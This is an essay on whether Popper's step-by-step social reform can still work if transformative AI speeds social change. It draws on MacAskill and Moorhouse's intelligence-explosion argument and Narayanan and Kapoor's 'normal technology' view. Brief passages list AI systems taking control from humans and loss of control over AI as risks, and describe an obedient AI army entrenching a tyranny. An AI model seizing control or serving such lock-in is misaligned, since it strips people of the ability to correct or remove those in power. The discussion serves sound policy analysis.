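# Whether piecemeal reform remains possible when transformative AI changes society very rapidly

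## What piecemeal reform is and what it requires

Piecemeal reform is a method of improving a society by changing a limited part of it, comparing the result with what the reformers expected, and adjusting. The philosopher Karl Popper developed it during the Second World War in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945, and as a book in 1957). He called it piecemeal social engineering and contrasted it with remodeling the whole of society on one design, which he called Utopian or holistic engineering.

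Piecemeal reform works by trying a measure, finding out what it did, and correcting it. The last two steps take time. If artificial intelligence packed several decades of social change into a few years, could a free society still improve itself this way, or would each result arrive too late to be useful?

Transformative AI here means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. An intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, is a period when AI does the research that improves AI, so progress accelerates sharply. Transformative AI could arrive without an explosion. It might remake the economy over forty years, which would let reformers work at a familiar pace. The hard case for piecemeal reform is change that is both large and very fast.

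Popper meant his method for an open society. He borrowed the term from the French philosopher Henri Bergson but used it to mean a society in which people can criticize, change and remove institutions and rulers without violence. Chapter 7 of *The Open Society* distinguishes democracy from tyranny by whether citizens can dismiss their government without bloodshed. They can remove a tyranny only by a successful revolution, so in most cases they cannot remove it at all. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) describes democracy on this account as the Socratic habit of self-criticism turned into a set of institutions.

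### One reform, from proposal to readjustment

In Chapter 9 of *The Open Society*, Popper argues that reformers should fight the worst and most urgent evils rather than seek the greatest ultimate good. His reason is partly moral and partly practical. People who suffer can say so, and others can hardly claim they would want to change places with them, so it is easier to agree on fighting suffering than on an ideal society. Reformers then plan for single institutions. His examples include health insurance, arbitration courts, budgets designed to counter a depression, and unemployment insurance.

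An imaginary country can illustrate the last of these. It has no such insurance, and people who lose their jobs fall behind on the rent within a month or two. The government proposes a fund into which workers and employers each pay a flat weekly sum. A worker who loses a job draws half the old wage for up to twenty-six weeks. Before the scheme starts, its designers write down that they expect fewer evictions, a fund that roughly balances, and spells out of work that are not much longer than before. Parliament passes the scheme and leaves pensions and wage law as they are.

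A year later evictions have fallen, but the fund is running short. Officials find that some factories now send workers home in every slack month and take them back afterward, because the fund covers the cost. Day laborers at the docks complain, through their union and in the newspapers, that they pay in every week they work but never work enough weeks in a row to qualify. Nobody had planned for either problem. The government keeps the fund and changes two rules, so that firms with more layoffs pay more and casual workers can add up scattered weeks. Officials then go back to watching the results. This process is error correction, which means noticing that a measure has failed, finding out why, and changing or reversing it.

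Britain's actual scheme grew in roughly this way. The National Insurance Act of 1911 covered about two and a quarter million workers in a handful of trades with unsteady employment, and Parliament extended the insurance to most manual workers only in 1920.

*The Poverty of Historicism* describes the same procedure in general terms (quoted in a 2024 Econlib commentary). The piecemeal engineer compares expected results with achieved ones at each step and watches for the unwanted consequences that any reform will have. He also avoids reforms too complex for him to disentangle causes from effects.

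### The conditions, and the time each one takes

Chapter 9 contains several conditions for all this to work, though Popper never sets them out as a list.

Reformers must be able to tell which change caused which effect. Popper thought that people learn most from "the alteration of one social institution at a time". If the imaginary government had abolished rent control in the same month that it opened the fund, nobody could have said which of the two changed the eviction figures. The rest of society must also stay roughly the same until the effect appears. If a benefit lasts twenty-six weeks, reformers must wait at least half a year after the first claim to learn how people fare when it runs out, and they cannot learn how the fund holds up in a recession until one happens.

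Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, reports an objection by the Turkish philosopher Gürol Irzik, who took Popper to be recommending that reformers change as few variables as possible, and each by a small amount. Irzik granted that this makes effects easier to trace, but objected that it cannot get very much done in a reasonable time, while changing many things at once produces joint effects that are hard to separate. Afisi, who writes with African countries in mind, adds that society will change quickly and in complicated ways whether or not reformers want it to. He proposes reforming many pieces at once and separating their effects with regression analysis, a statistical technique that estimates how far each of several factors accounts for a result.

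Regression is a sound but limited remedy, and it makes the "one at a time" requirement less strict. But it needs many observations in which the factors vary independently of one another, and these must come either from years of records or from many places doing different things in the same year.

Failures must also do little damage and be easy to correct. When a plan for a single institution goes wrong, Popper wrote, the damage is not very great and readjustment not very difficult. He also worried that a grave enough mistake would destroy people's willingness to try further reforms. Keeping a reform small helps, but losses can still grow until the mistake is corrected. A fund that loses the same sum every month loses twelve times that sum if the correction takes a year, and 120 times if it takes ten. The condition therefore depends on response time, which runs from the start of a harm until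 a correction takes effect and includes noticing, deciding and acting. It also depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and how easily people can undo the effects of a step. A minister can restore a contribution rate in the next budget, but it is harder to give a family back the home it lost.

Piecemeal reform also requires repeated trials, because the first readjustment will usually contain mistakes of its own. Suppose one round of the insurance reform takes three years, from first payment to corrected rule. If the labor market keeps roughly the same shape for thirty years, the reformers get ten rounds. If the same thirty years of change happen in three, they get only one, unless each round also becomes shorter.

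Finally, complaints must reach the people in charge. Popper made this point with the example of a benevolent dictator. Authoritarian rule discourages criticism, so the dictator will not easily hear that a measure is hurting people. Without such complaints, he can hardly find out whether his measures do what he intended. In the insurance example, the dockers' complaint provided information that no official statistic did. Complaints also take time, because people must feel the harm, connect it with the measure, and find someone who will listen. If the government ignores them, they must wait for an election.

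In a later essay, "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition", Popper argued that nobody can act rationally in a world whose responses are wholly unpredictable, and that traditions and institutions supply much of the regularity people count on. Chapter 9 takes this for granted. It is the closest he came to saying that the method needs a fairly steady background, though he did not think the background had to be constant. In section 25 of *The Poverty of Historicism*, he considered the objection that social conditions differ from one period to the next, so no experiment is truly repeatable. He answered that only further experiment can show which differences matter. This is a good answer for differences that last long enough for someone to run the experiment.

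None of these conditions includes a set number of years. Popper counted opening a new shop as an experiment, and a shopkeeper may learn within weeks that there is too little demand for another bakery on the street. He also saw it as a merit of piecemeal reform that reformers can start on an urgent evil at any time, whereas believers in an ideal state tend to put off action until conditions improve.

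Popper expected the gains from reform to add up slowly, over generations. In a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", which the blogger leontrolski reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022), he told his audience to be satisfied with making things a little less terrible and a little less unjust in each generation. He said that anyone who rebuilt society in one stroke would make many mistakes and could remove them only by "a long and laborious process of improvement". His argument does not require reform to take generations, but it does require each round of trial and correction to finish before the thing being tried has turned into something else.

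Leão (2015), in *Into the Practical Application of Piecemeal Social Engineering*, treats the delay between acting on an evil and seeing the result as a structural problem of the method that practice can reduce but not eliminate. During the delay, the evil may get worse, and the government may intervene more heavily before it knows what the first intervention did. In the insurance case, the government might double the benefit in month three because evictions had not yet fallen.

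The Econlib commentary objects that social policy often gives poor feedback at any speed. It uses the writer David Epstein's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where rules are stable and feedback is quick and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where feedback may be late, missing or misleading. It counts car design as kind, even when the car is complicated, and health policy as wicked. Its main example is American health care, which the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav describe as the product of decades of patches, each responding to problems caused by earlier ones.

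How much this counts against Popper is debatable, because a series of patches that nobody tests against a stated expectation or withdraws is only half of what he proposed. Still, American reformers had plenty of time, and that alone was not enough for them to learn. Piecemeal reform may fail in a very fast transition, but it already fails fairly often in slow ones.

### How far the method reaches

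Popper's two books do not quite agree on whether piecemeal reform must be small. Chapter 9 of *The Open Society* ties learning to changing one institution at a time, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the method as small in scale for that reason. Section 21 of *The Poverty of Historicism* sets no limit on scale. Leão reports that Popper there counted as piecemeal both the reform of a constitution and a series of reforms that share one general tendency. Popper said the difference from holistic engineering lay less in scale than "in caution and in preparedness for unavoidable surprises". Cornelissen quotes Popper's related remark that the piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while the holist has decided beforehand that complete reconstruction is possible and necessary.

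Cornelissen thinks Popper loses his distinction if scope is open, because whether a large program was acceptable then depends on the experiment's success rather than on any principle. Popper's own judgments lend this charge some support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when he wrote the two books he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal planning, which few readers would now guess from his definition.

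The two books can be partly reconciled, though. *The Poverty of Historicism* keeps the rule against reforms so complex that no one can trace causes and effects. On that reading, a reform may be as large as people can still learn from, but they learn most easily by changing one institution at a time. The upper limit would then depend on circumstances. Better statistics would raise it, and rapid change in the rest of society would lower it, because more of what happened after a reform would have other causes.

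Popper also allowed that large-scale methods sometimes work. His imagined opponent points out that mechanical engineers plan complicated machines, and even whole factories, all at once. Popper replies in chapter 9 that they can do this because they and their predecessors have already made many mistakes on earlier machines. A manufacturer who wants a new engine first has a model built and improved through small adjustments. The large-scale method works only where piecemeal trials have supplied detailed experience, and only within the range of that experience. Popper wrote that the knowledge needed for large-scale social engineering did not exist "at present", and Cornelissen notes that the phrase allows for such knowledge in the future. The limit on range is the harder condition to meet. A country that has run unemployment insurance for fifty years could safely draw up a complete new scheme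 for a labor market like the old one. That experience would be a much weaker guide if most jobs had disappeared or been replaced by new ones.

Popper's case against comprehensive planning follows from the same premises. The planners lack the knowledge they claim, because nobody has experience of rebuilding a whole society, and when everything changes at once they cannot trace a bad result to any one measure. Their design needs strong central rule by a few people. Reconstruction causes wide and lasting hardship, so the rulers must ignore many complaints, and they silence reasonable ones along with the rest. No rational method exists for settling which ultimate ideal is right, so disputes among planners end in force. The work also takes so long that the ideal is likely to change before it is finished. When people fail to fit the new institutions, the planners try to remold them, and after that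 no test could count against the plan, since the planners can treat every failure as a sign that people need more remolding. In practice, Popper thought, surprises force the planners to improvise, and they end up doing piecemeal work badly, which he called "unplanned planning".

### Lindblom's incrementalism

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar recommendation by a different argument. His article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) opens with an administrator making policy on inflation. In theory, this official would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings, then list every possible policy and work out all its consequences. Lindblom argued that nobody has enough information, time or intellectual capacity to do this for a complex problem. Administrators instead compare a few options that differ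 slightly from existing policy, choose one, and return to the problem later. He argued that this lets them learn from error, because small steps rarely produce lasting disasters and each step tests the forecast behind the last. Bargaining is equally important to his case. People who disagree about ends can often agree on a measure, as when American liberals backed wider old-age insurance to strengthen welfare and conservatives backed it to weaken union demands for private pensions. For Lindblom, such agreement is the practical test of a good policy. He also expected that, with many organized interests involved, a value neglected by one agency would usually be defended by another.

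Popper asks whether a measure reduced the suffering it was aimed at, and a measure that every party likes can fail that test. Lindblom's version is therefore easier to satisfy in a legislature but weaker as a way of finding out whether a measure worked. In "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), he argued that a quick succession of small steps can change a society more than an occasional large reform. But the parties must agree on each step, and to do that they need to know roughly what they stand to gain or lose. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror had objected in 1964 that muddling through works only when present policies are broadly satisfactory, the problems stay largely the same over time, and so do the available means of dealing with them. Transformative AI would strain all three conditions, and the two about problems and means would fail first, because new technology changes what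 the problems are and what governments can do about them.

### Five answers

Writers who have considered very rapid change, from AI or other causes, give five answers to whether piecemeal reform can survive it. Some hold that rapid change removes the conditions that such reform needs, so that mistakes pile up or become permanent before anyone can correct them. Others expect society to change slowly enough for ordinary reform, because new inventions take a long time to come into everyday use. A third group accepts that AI could outrun reform and concludes that governments or developers should slow AI down. A fourth would rather speed up reform, and argues that legislatures, regulators and courts can learn to notice, decide and act much faster than they do now, perhaps with the help of AI. A fifth believes that a transition this large and quick calls for comprehensive planning, which Popper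 thought could not work.

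## The view that rapid AI progress removes the conditions for step-by-step reform

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest case that very fast AI progress would leave little room for ordinary reform. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in roughly ten years. Societies would then face a series of large, hard-to-reverse decisions, by default without time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". The paper is about how to prepare for such a period and isn't a response to Popper, but its arguments bear on nearly every condition that piecemeal reform needs.

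### A century of progress in a decade

The argument begins with the supply of research labor. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the amount of research AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year. The computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, so developers could run about 25 times as many copies each year. They consider the 25-fold figure an underestimate because newer models are also more capable.

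This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the work. It matters once AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that research requires, a point they call parity and expect within two decades, perhaps within one. (GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI was completing 26% of the AI company Anthropic's internal AI research work with only high-level supervision.) After parity, total research effort would grow at the pace of AI rather than of human recruitment.

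In the paper's conservative scenario for the following ten years, limited power supplies have stopped training runs from getting bigger, and AI does not improve its own software in an accelerating loop. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computing power for running models doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (One later sentence gives ten billion, but the table and the growth calculation both use ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, AI does speed up its own improvement, and research effort grows a hundred trillion-fold.

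Technology does not improve in proportion to research effort. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another, and the easy discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects with a standard model from growth economics:

g = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is total research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. Doubling research effort raises the growth rate by about 68%. Each time the technology level doubles, the same effort produces only about a fifth of the growth rate, so keeping the growth rate constant takes about nine times the effort.

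When research effort grows at its usual 4% a year, technology in this model improves by 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century. Achieving the same improvement in ten years requires research effort to increase 600- to 1,000-fold, which is close to doubling every year. In the conservative scenario, research effort increases ten-million-fold. The model then has technology improving fifty-fold, which would take more than three hundred years at the old pace.

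These numbers are far outside the range of the model's evidence. The key estimates come from 1930 to 2015, and worldwide research effort rose about twentyfold over roughly that period, so no one has observed the effects of a ten million-fold rise.

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time. To allow for this, they raise the required increase to ten thousandfold, which is still far below ten million-fold. They add that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy biology could make up for a standstill in drug trials. Abundant AI labor would also let people design much better experiments. In a footnote, they consider a less favorable model, where research increasingly has to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. In that model, the same ten million-fold increase raises yearly progress only about thirteenfold, even if discoveries never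 get harder to make, and they grant that the case is then no longer clear. Overall, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow AI down.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) disagrees, arguing that real-world experiments take time that no amount of intelligence can remove, though it grants that purely digital fields can run trials much faster. This limit does little to help piecemeal reform, because it also applies to social experiments, such as a trial of a new pension rule. If digital technology speeds up while social experiments do not, reformers fall behind the fastest-changing part of the world.

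### What speeds up and what does not

Rapid AI progress would be difficult to handle because it would speed up some processes and not others. If every process sped up equally, the same history would happen in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the century from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a different and much riskier course. We can also imagine technology changing at its historical rate while everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day.

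People can't easily think, learn or negotiate faster, and institutions follow fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced the trial results, possibly because a rule required the agency to give at least 15 days' notice. If the world were changing ten times as fast, as much would happen during that month as now happens in ten months.

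*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also expects that regulation, democratic procedures and law might lag behind AI. It adds that acceleration is most likely at first in narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. It is much easier to verify that a program passes its tests than that a welfare reform worked. AI may therefore be least helpful at first in judging whether reforms have succeeded, which is what reformers most need to know.

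### Two grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call developments "grand challenges" when how people handle them greatly affects the value of present and future life. Their list includes new weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that take control from humans, and races to claim resources in space. It also includes opportunities, such as sharing great new wealth.

One of their examples is the automated army. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order or change sides. An army and a civil service of obedient AI systems would end that dependence. A government could adopt them in small steps and for decent reasons, first for supply, then for border patrols, then for policing, and each step might look like a successful trial. If the head of government then refused to leave office, citizens would discover the mistake only when they could no longer correct it.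 The country would be a tyranny in Popper's sense, and even a revolution might fail against such an army. Because the regime could copy loyal AI systems unchanged for as long as it liked, the result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that later people find very hard to change.

The legal standing of AI systems raises a different problem, because nobody knows which systems, if any, are conscious. This makes it hard to find out whether a law protecting them has prevented any suffering. The dockers in the unemployment insurance example could complain, and officials had good reason to believe them. An AI system's complaint is much weaker evidence, because companies have commercial reasons to build some systems that act as if they have feelings and to train others to deny having any. Mistakes could also spread quickly. If each copy of a system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest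 would hold most of the power. A thousand copies, doubling every month, would pass a billion in twenty months, well within one parliamentary term.

### The argument against piecemeal reform

Applied to Popper's method, the case runs as follows.

1. Once AI can do most research, roughly a century of technological change may arrive in about ten years.
2. Noticing a harm, deciding what to do and acting on it depend on people and on institutional schedules, so they will speed up much less.
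3. Reformers will often be unable to observe what a measure did before the situation it was meant for has passed.
4. Several large changes will overlap, so reformers will be unable to tell which of them caused a result.
5. Some decisions made early in the period will be very hard or impossible to undo.
6. Piecemeal reform works only where people can observe effects in time, separate their causes and undo mistakes.
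7. Piecemeal reform will therefore fail for many of the most important decisions of the period.

Rapid change could keep officials from learning whether the unemployment fund works. The fund pays benefits for twenty-six weeks, and at ten times the current speed, society would go through five years of change in that time. By the time officials learn how people fare when the payments run out, the factories that used to lay off workers in slack months may employ nobody. It would also be hard to separate the fund's effects from those of other changes. Evictions might fall because the fund works, because robots have made housing cheap, or because the government has begun to pay every household a share of the profits from AI. Statistical methods could help only if these changes reached different places at different times.

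Premises 3 and 4 apply more to some reforms than to others. A city that changes its rules for sidewalk delivery robots, for example, may still learn within weeks whether accidents have fallen. Premise 5 depends less on pace, since an irreversible decision is dangerous even when change is slow. Premise 1 also does not establish premise 3, because the growth model describes technology, and people may take years to adopt a machine that already exists. Reformers become unable to observe the effects of a reform only if daily life and work change nearly as fast as the technology does.

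Defenders of free societies can answer that open experiment is the best way people have found to cope with an uncertain future. Virginia Postrel made this case in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She called the open-ended process of invention, competition and correction "dynamism" and contrasted it with "stasis", the wish for a controlled and stable society. Toner (2025) uses the same contrast in *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* to criticize some AI safety proposals.

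A reply from game theory is that dynamism breaks down when the rules and payoffs change faster than people can learn them. Take two firms that trade every month. Either could gain once by delivering poor goods, but honesty earns more over time because a cheated partner stops buying. The firms can learn this only if the gains and penalties stay much the same for many months. If new technology keeps changing what each firm can make and hide, a bad delivery may result from cheating or from changed conditions, and neither firm knows whether the partnership will be worth anything next year. People can deal with chance when they know the odds, as dice players do, but these firms don't know the rules or the payoffs. Postrel wanted people to be able to make lasting commitments, much as Popper thought rational action needed some regularity in the background. Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock*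 (1970) that accelerating change would disorient people and make societies unstable unless they managed its pace.

This reply is not an argument against all fast change. If a country builds houses or power plants twice as quickly, most of its rules and incentives stay the same. The reply also leaves open how fast is too fast.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Technologies can become hard to correct even when they develop at ordinary speeds. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air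 pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. By the time those harms were plain, other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing them as well.

Fast change makes the dilemma worse if adoption speeds up and government does not. Suppose twenty years pass between the first clear evidence of smog and the point when a country's suburbs and jobs all depend on cars. A legislature that needs five years to act has time to spare. If the same change takes two years, the legislature acts three years too late.

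Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects would fail, so he advised people to choose options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) traces this advice to Popper's view that people always make errors and to Lindblom's incrementalism. In practice, it meant keeping several technologies available, and preferring many small units to a few large ones and low fixed costs to high ones. His cautionary cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which took a long time to build, cost a great deal before they produced anything, and needed specialized infrastructure. He also held that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps. A government following this advice that wanted AI in its tax office would try several suppliers on one-year contracts before rebuilding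 the office around one of them.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility usually costs more. Croy objects that nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from gasoline cars, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring it or of correcting it late. Croy proposes that developers always include some correctable options among those they pursue. He also notes that prediction improves by degrees, since people in 1990 could foresee far more about the electric car than people in 1908 could about the gasoline car. His objection is fair, but a government can often rank its options by flexibility without estimating their costs. For example, it can tell that a one-year contract with an AI supplier is easier to end than a twenty-year one, even if it cannot predict what will go wrong.

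Competition is a more serious obstacle. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that competition between firms or countries narrows the options people consider. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this pressure to grow, because countries that take shortcuts on safety could pull ahead of more careful ones. Genus and Stirling also accept that problems that need urgent, broad change, such as climate change, are difficult for Collingridge's incrementalism, although small steps can add up to a large change. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, suggests that examining what people can know separately from what they can control may reveal ways to manage risk even when change is large and disruptive.

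### Preparing without a blueprint

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that societies should start preparing before the fast period begins. They would spread data centers and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls the most advanced AI. They want civil servants who handle sensitive work to have access to the best AI tools and to start training with them now. They suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning research, because a series of modest advances might otherwise never cause alarm. They would also like to slow the fastest phase, for instance by requiring safety tests before developers release a model.

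The full paper behind GovAI's summary (2026) adds emergency plans for severe effects on jobs, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI. It also recommends that citizens and civil society groups have AI systems good enough to detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. Those systems would help complaints keep reaching those in power, which they did not do under Popper's benevolent dictator.

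These proposals contain no design for society as a whole, so they are not comprehensive planning. Most either shorten response time or keep choices open for later. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries agree, at least for a time, not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval. This would leave decisions about other stars to people who will know more. They also warn against fitting new events into a story decided beforehand. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a similar approach from the research organization RAND. In its "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States, RAND recommends spending money now to preserve options, on the premise that much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

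Popper would probably have objected to one part of MacAskill and Moorhouse's program, which is to have more responsible people in charge of AI companies and governments when the fast period begins. They want this partly because replacing leaders takes months or years. In Chapter 7 of *The Open Society*, Popper argued that the old question "Who should rule?" misleads political thinkers. He wanted to ask instead how to organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. Spreading control of computing power fits that advice. Choosing responsible leaders is sensible too, but it offers no protection if the choice is wrong.

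### Whether preparation needs impossible forecasts

Preparation seems to require forecasts of large changes, which Popper thought nobody could make reliably. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that decision-makers in 1925 could not have anticipated most of the century ahead, and that many coming challenges may be ones nobody has imagined. They answer that people need to prepare early only for the challenges that cannot wait.

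Some challenges can wait for aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans and reliably acts as people intend. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by older methods today gains little. By the same reasoning, most work on nanotechnology and on technologies that reshape people's preferences could also wait.

Some challenges will arrive before advanced AI can help with them. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and it would then control the more capable systems that came later. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and AI may not speed this up much. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If so, both have a reason to promise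 now that they will share, but a country that had already won would have no such reason.

This answer reduces the need for foresight but does not remove it, because sorting challenges by when they will arrive requires a forecast. If trustworthy AI advice comes later than expected, some of the problems left for it will arrive first. The general measures depend least on getting the order right. For example, civil servants who know how to use AI will be useful whichever challenge arrives next. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance and say that much of it has little downside if the explosion never happens. That is true of training civil servants, but less clearly true of early rules on space resources or the rights of AI systems, which may rest on wrong guesses and still last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that the last major space treaty has stood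 almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

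## The view that society will change slowly enough for ordinary reform

People may take decades to reorganize their lives around a technology that already exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their account of AI on this delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society as much as electricity and the internet did, and as gradually. If they are right about the pace, reformers will have about as much time to watch and correct their measures as they had in earlier technological revolutions.

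### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, innovation turns the methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. For a powerful technology, diffusion may require new laws, new habits and differently organized firms. For example, a model that can read X-rays is an invention, and a program that shows its readings to radiologists is a product. When a hospital buys the program, diffusion has hardly begun, because the hospital still has to decide who is responsible for a missed tumor, retrain its staff and change how it schedules patients.

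Benefits and harms come mostly from use, so Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds however fast AI methods improve.

AI spreads most slowly where its mistakes do the most harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly copying a diagnosis that somebody had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move carefully. Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old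 statistical techniques.

The need for safety also slows product development. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but the process took more than twenty years because developers could not put many more cars on the road until the existing ones were safe enough.

Even when the risks are low, people need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In addition, much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so an AI system cannot simply read it.

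Narayanan gave another reason in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. Before AI, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is finding out what customers need, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the finished program. If AI cut the coding time to zero, two-thirds of the work would remain, so the engineer would finish only 1.5 times as fast. Going any faster would require reducing that remaining work, which Narayanan thinks AI is not shrinking and may be enlarging.

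### How factories came to use electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. A typical large factory then had one steam engine, which drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Most of the first owners to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and they gained little. The economic historian Paul David reported in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

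The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them across a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings and new ways of controlling production and of hiring and training workers, all of which manufacturers had to discover by experiment. Owners with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it early. Cutover's *AI adoption: technology arrives fast, changes society slowly* reports that electricity did not supply 75% of manufacturing power until 1929. By David's account, electricity barely showed in productivity statistics for about forty years after Edison's station opened.

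Reformers could use such a long period to replace laws that failed. New York passed a compulsory compensation law for injured workers in 1910, and the state's highest court struck it down the next year. Voters amended the state constitution in 1913, and a new law took effect in 1914. Replacing the failed law took four years, while the electrification of factories took almost fifty. If the factories had electrified in five years, the new law would have arrived when the change was nearly complete.

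AI needs data centers, but it reaches users through wires and devices they already have, which weakens electricity as a precedent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can now give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability almost at once. They say they were wrong to dismiss the widespread feeling of unusual speed as a cognitive bias, as they first did. But they still distinguish access from use. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

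A more serious difference is that a sufficiently capable AI system could help reorganize the workplace around itself, which an electric motor could not do. It could write new procedures, connect old databases and train the staff, and new firms could be built around it without waiting for old ones to convert. That would shorten the stage that took forty years with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that many delays have little to do with a shortage of technical skill. American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. But air traffic control has no competitors, and a law firm or retailer that reorganized so slowly might lose its customers to a faster one.

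### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's social effects are unpredictable even if the technology spreads slowly. They therefore want policy to build resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working, rather than focus on preventing one forecast catastrophe. The policy they criticize most is nonproliferation, which limits how many people or countries can get powerful AI.

One of their reasons is that the risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to forecast. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, or a precise model of them, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Acting on a wrong estimate could also do harm, because the remedies conflict. A government that fears an uncontrollable superintelligence will want a few closely watched organizations to hold the most powerful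 systems, but this concentration makes matters worse if the greater danger is that people will use AI to enrich themselves or to undermine democracy.

They also think that restricting models is a poor way to prevent misuse. The same request for a persuasive email could come from an advertiser or a fraudster, and the model has no way to distinguish them. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message, and they still work if someone steals or copies the model.

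Their proposals include reporting rules for AI failures, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, and several regulators instead of one. Most of these would help piecemeal reform directly. Failure reports and whistleblowers, for example, bring officials bad news they might otherwise not hear. Like Popper's advice about bad rulers, the proposals assume that something will go wrong without predicting what.

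Even when society changes slowly, reformers still face the old difficulty of connecting causes with effects. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a car hits someone, investigators can usually find out what failed, and Cruise lost its license and fell behind its competitor Waymo. The effects of social media feeds are much harder to trace. Researchers still dispute them, and regulators have acted slowly even though the feeds have been around for many years.

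### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the prediction depends on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, and he gives five reasons for doubt.

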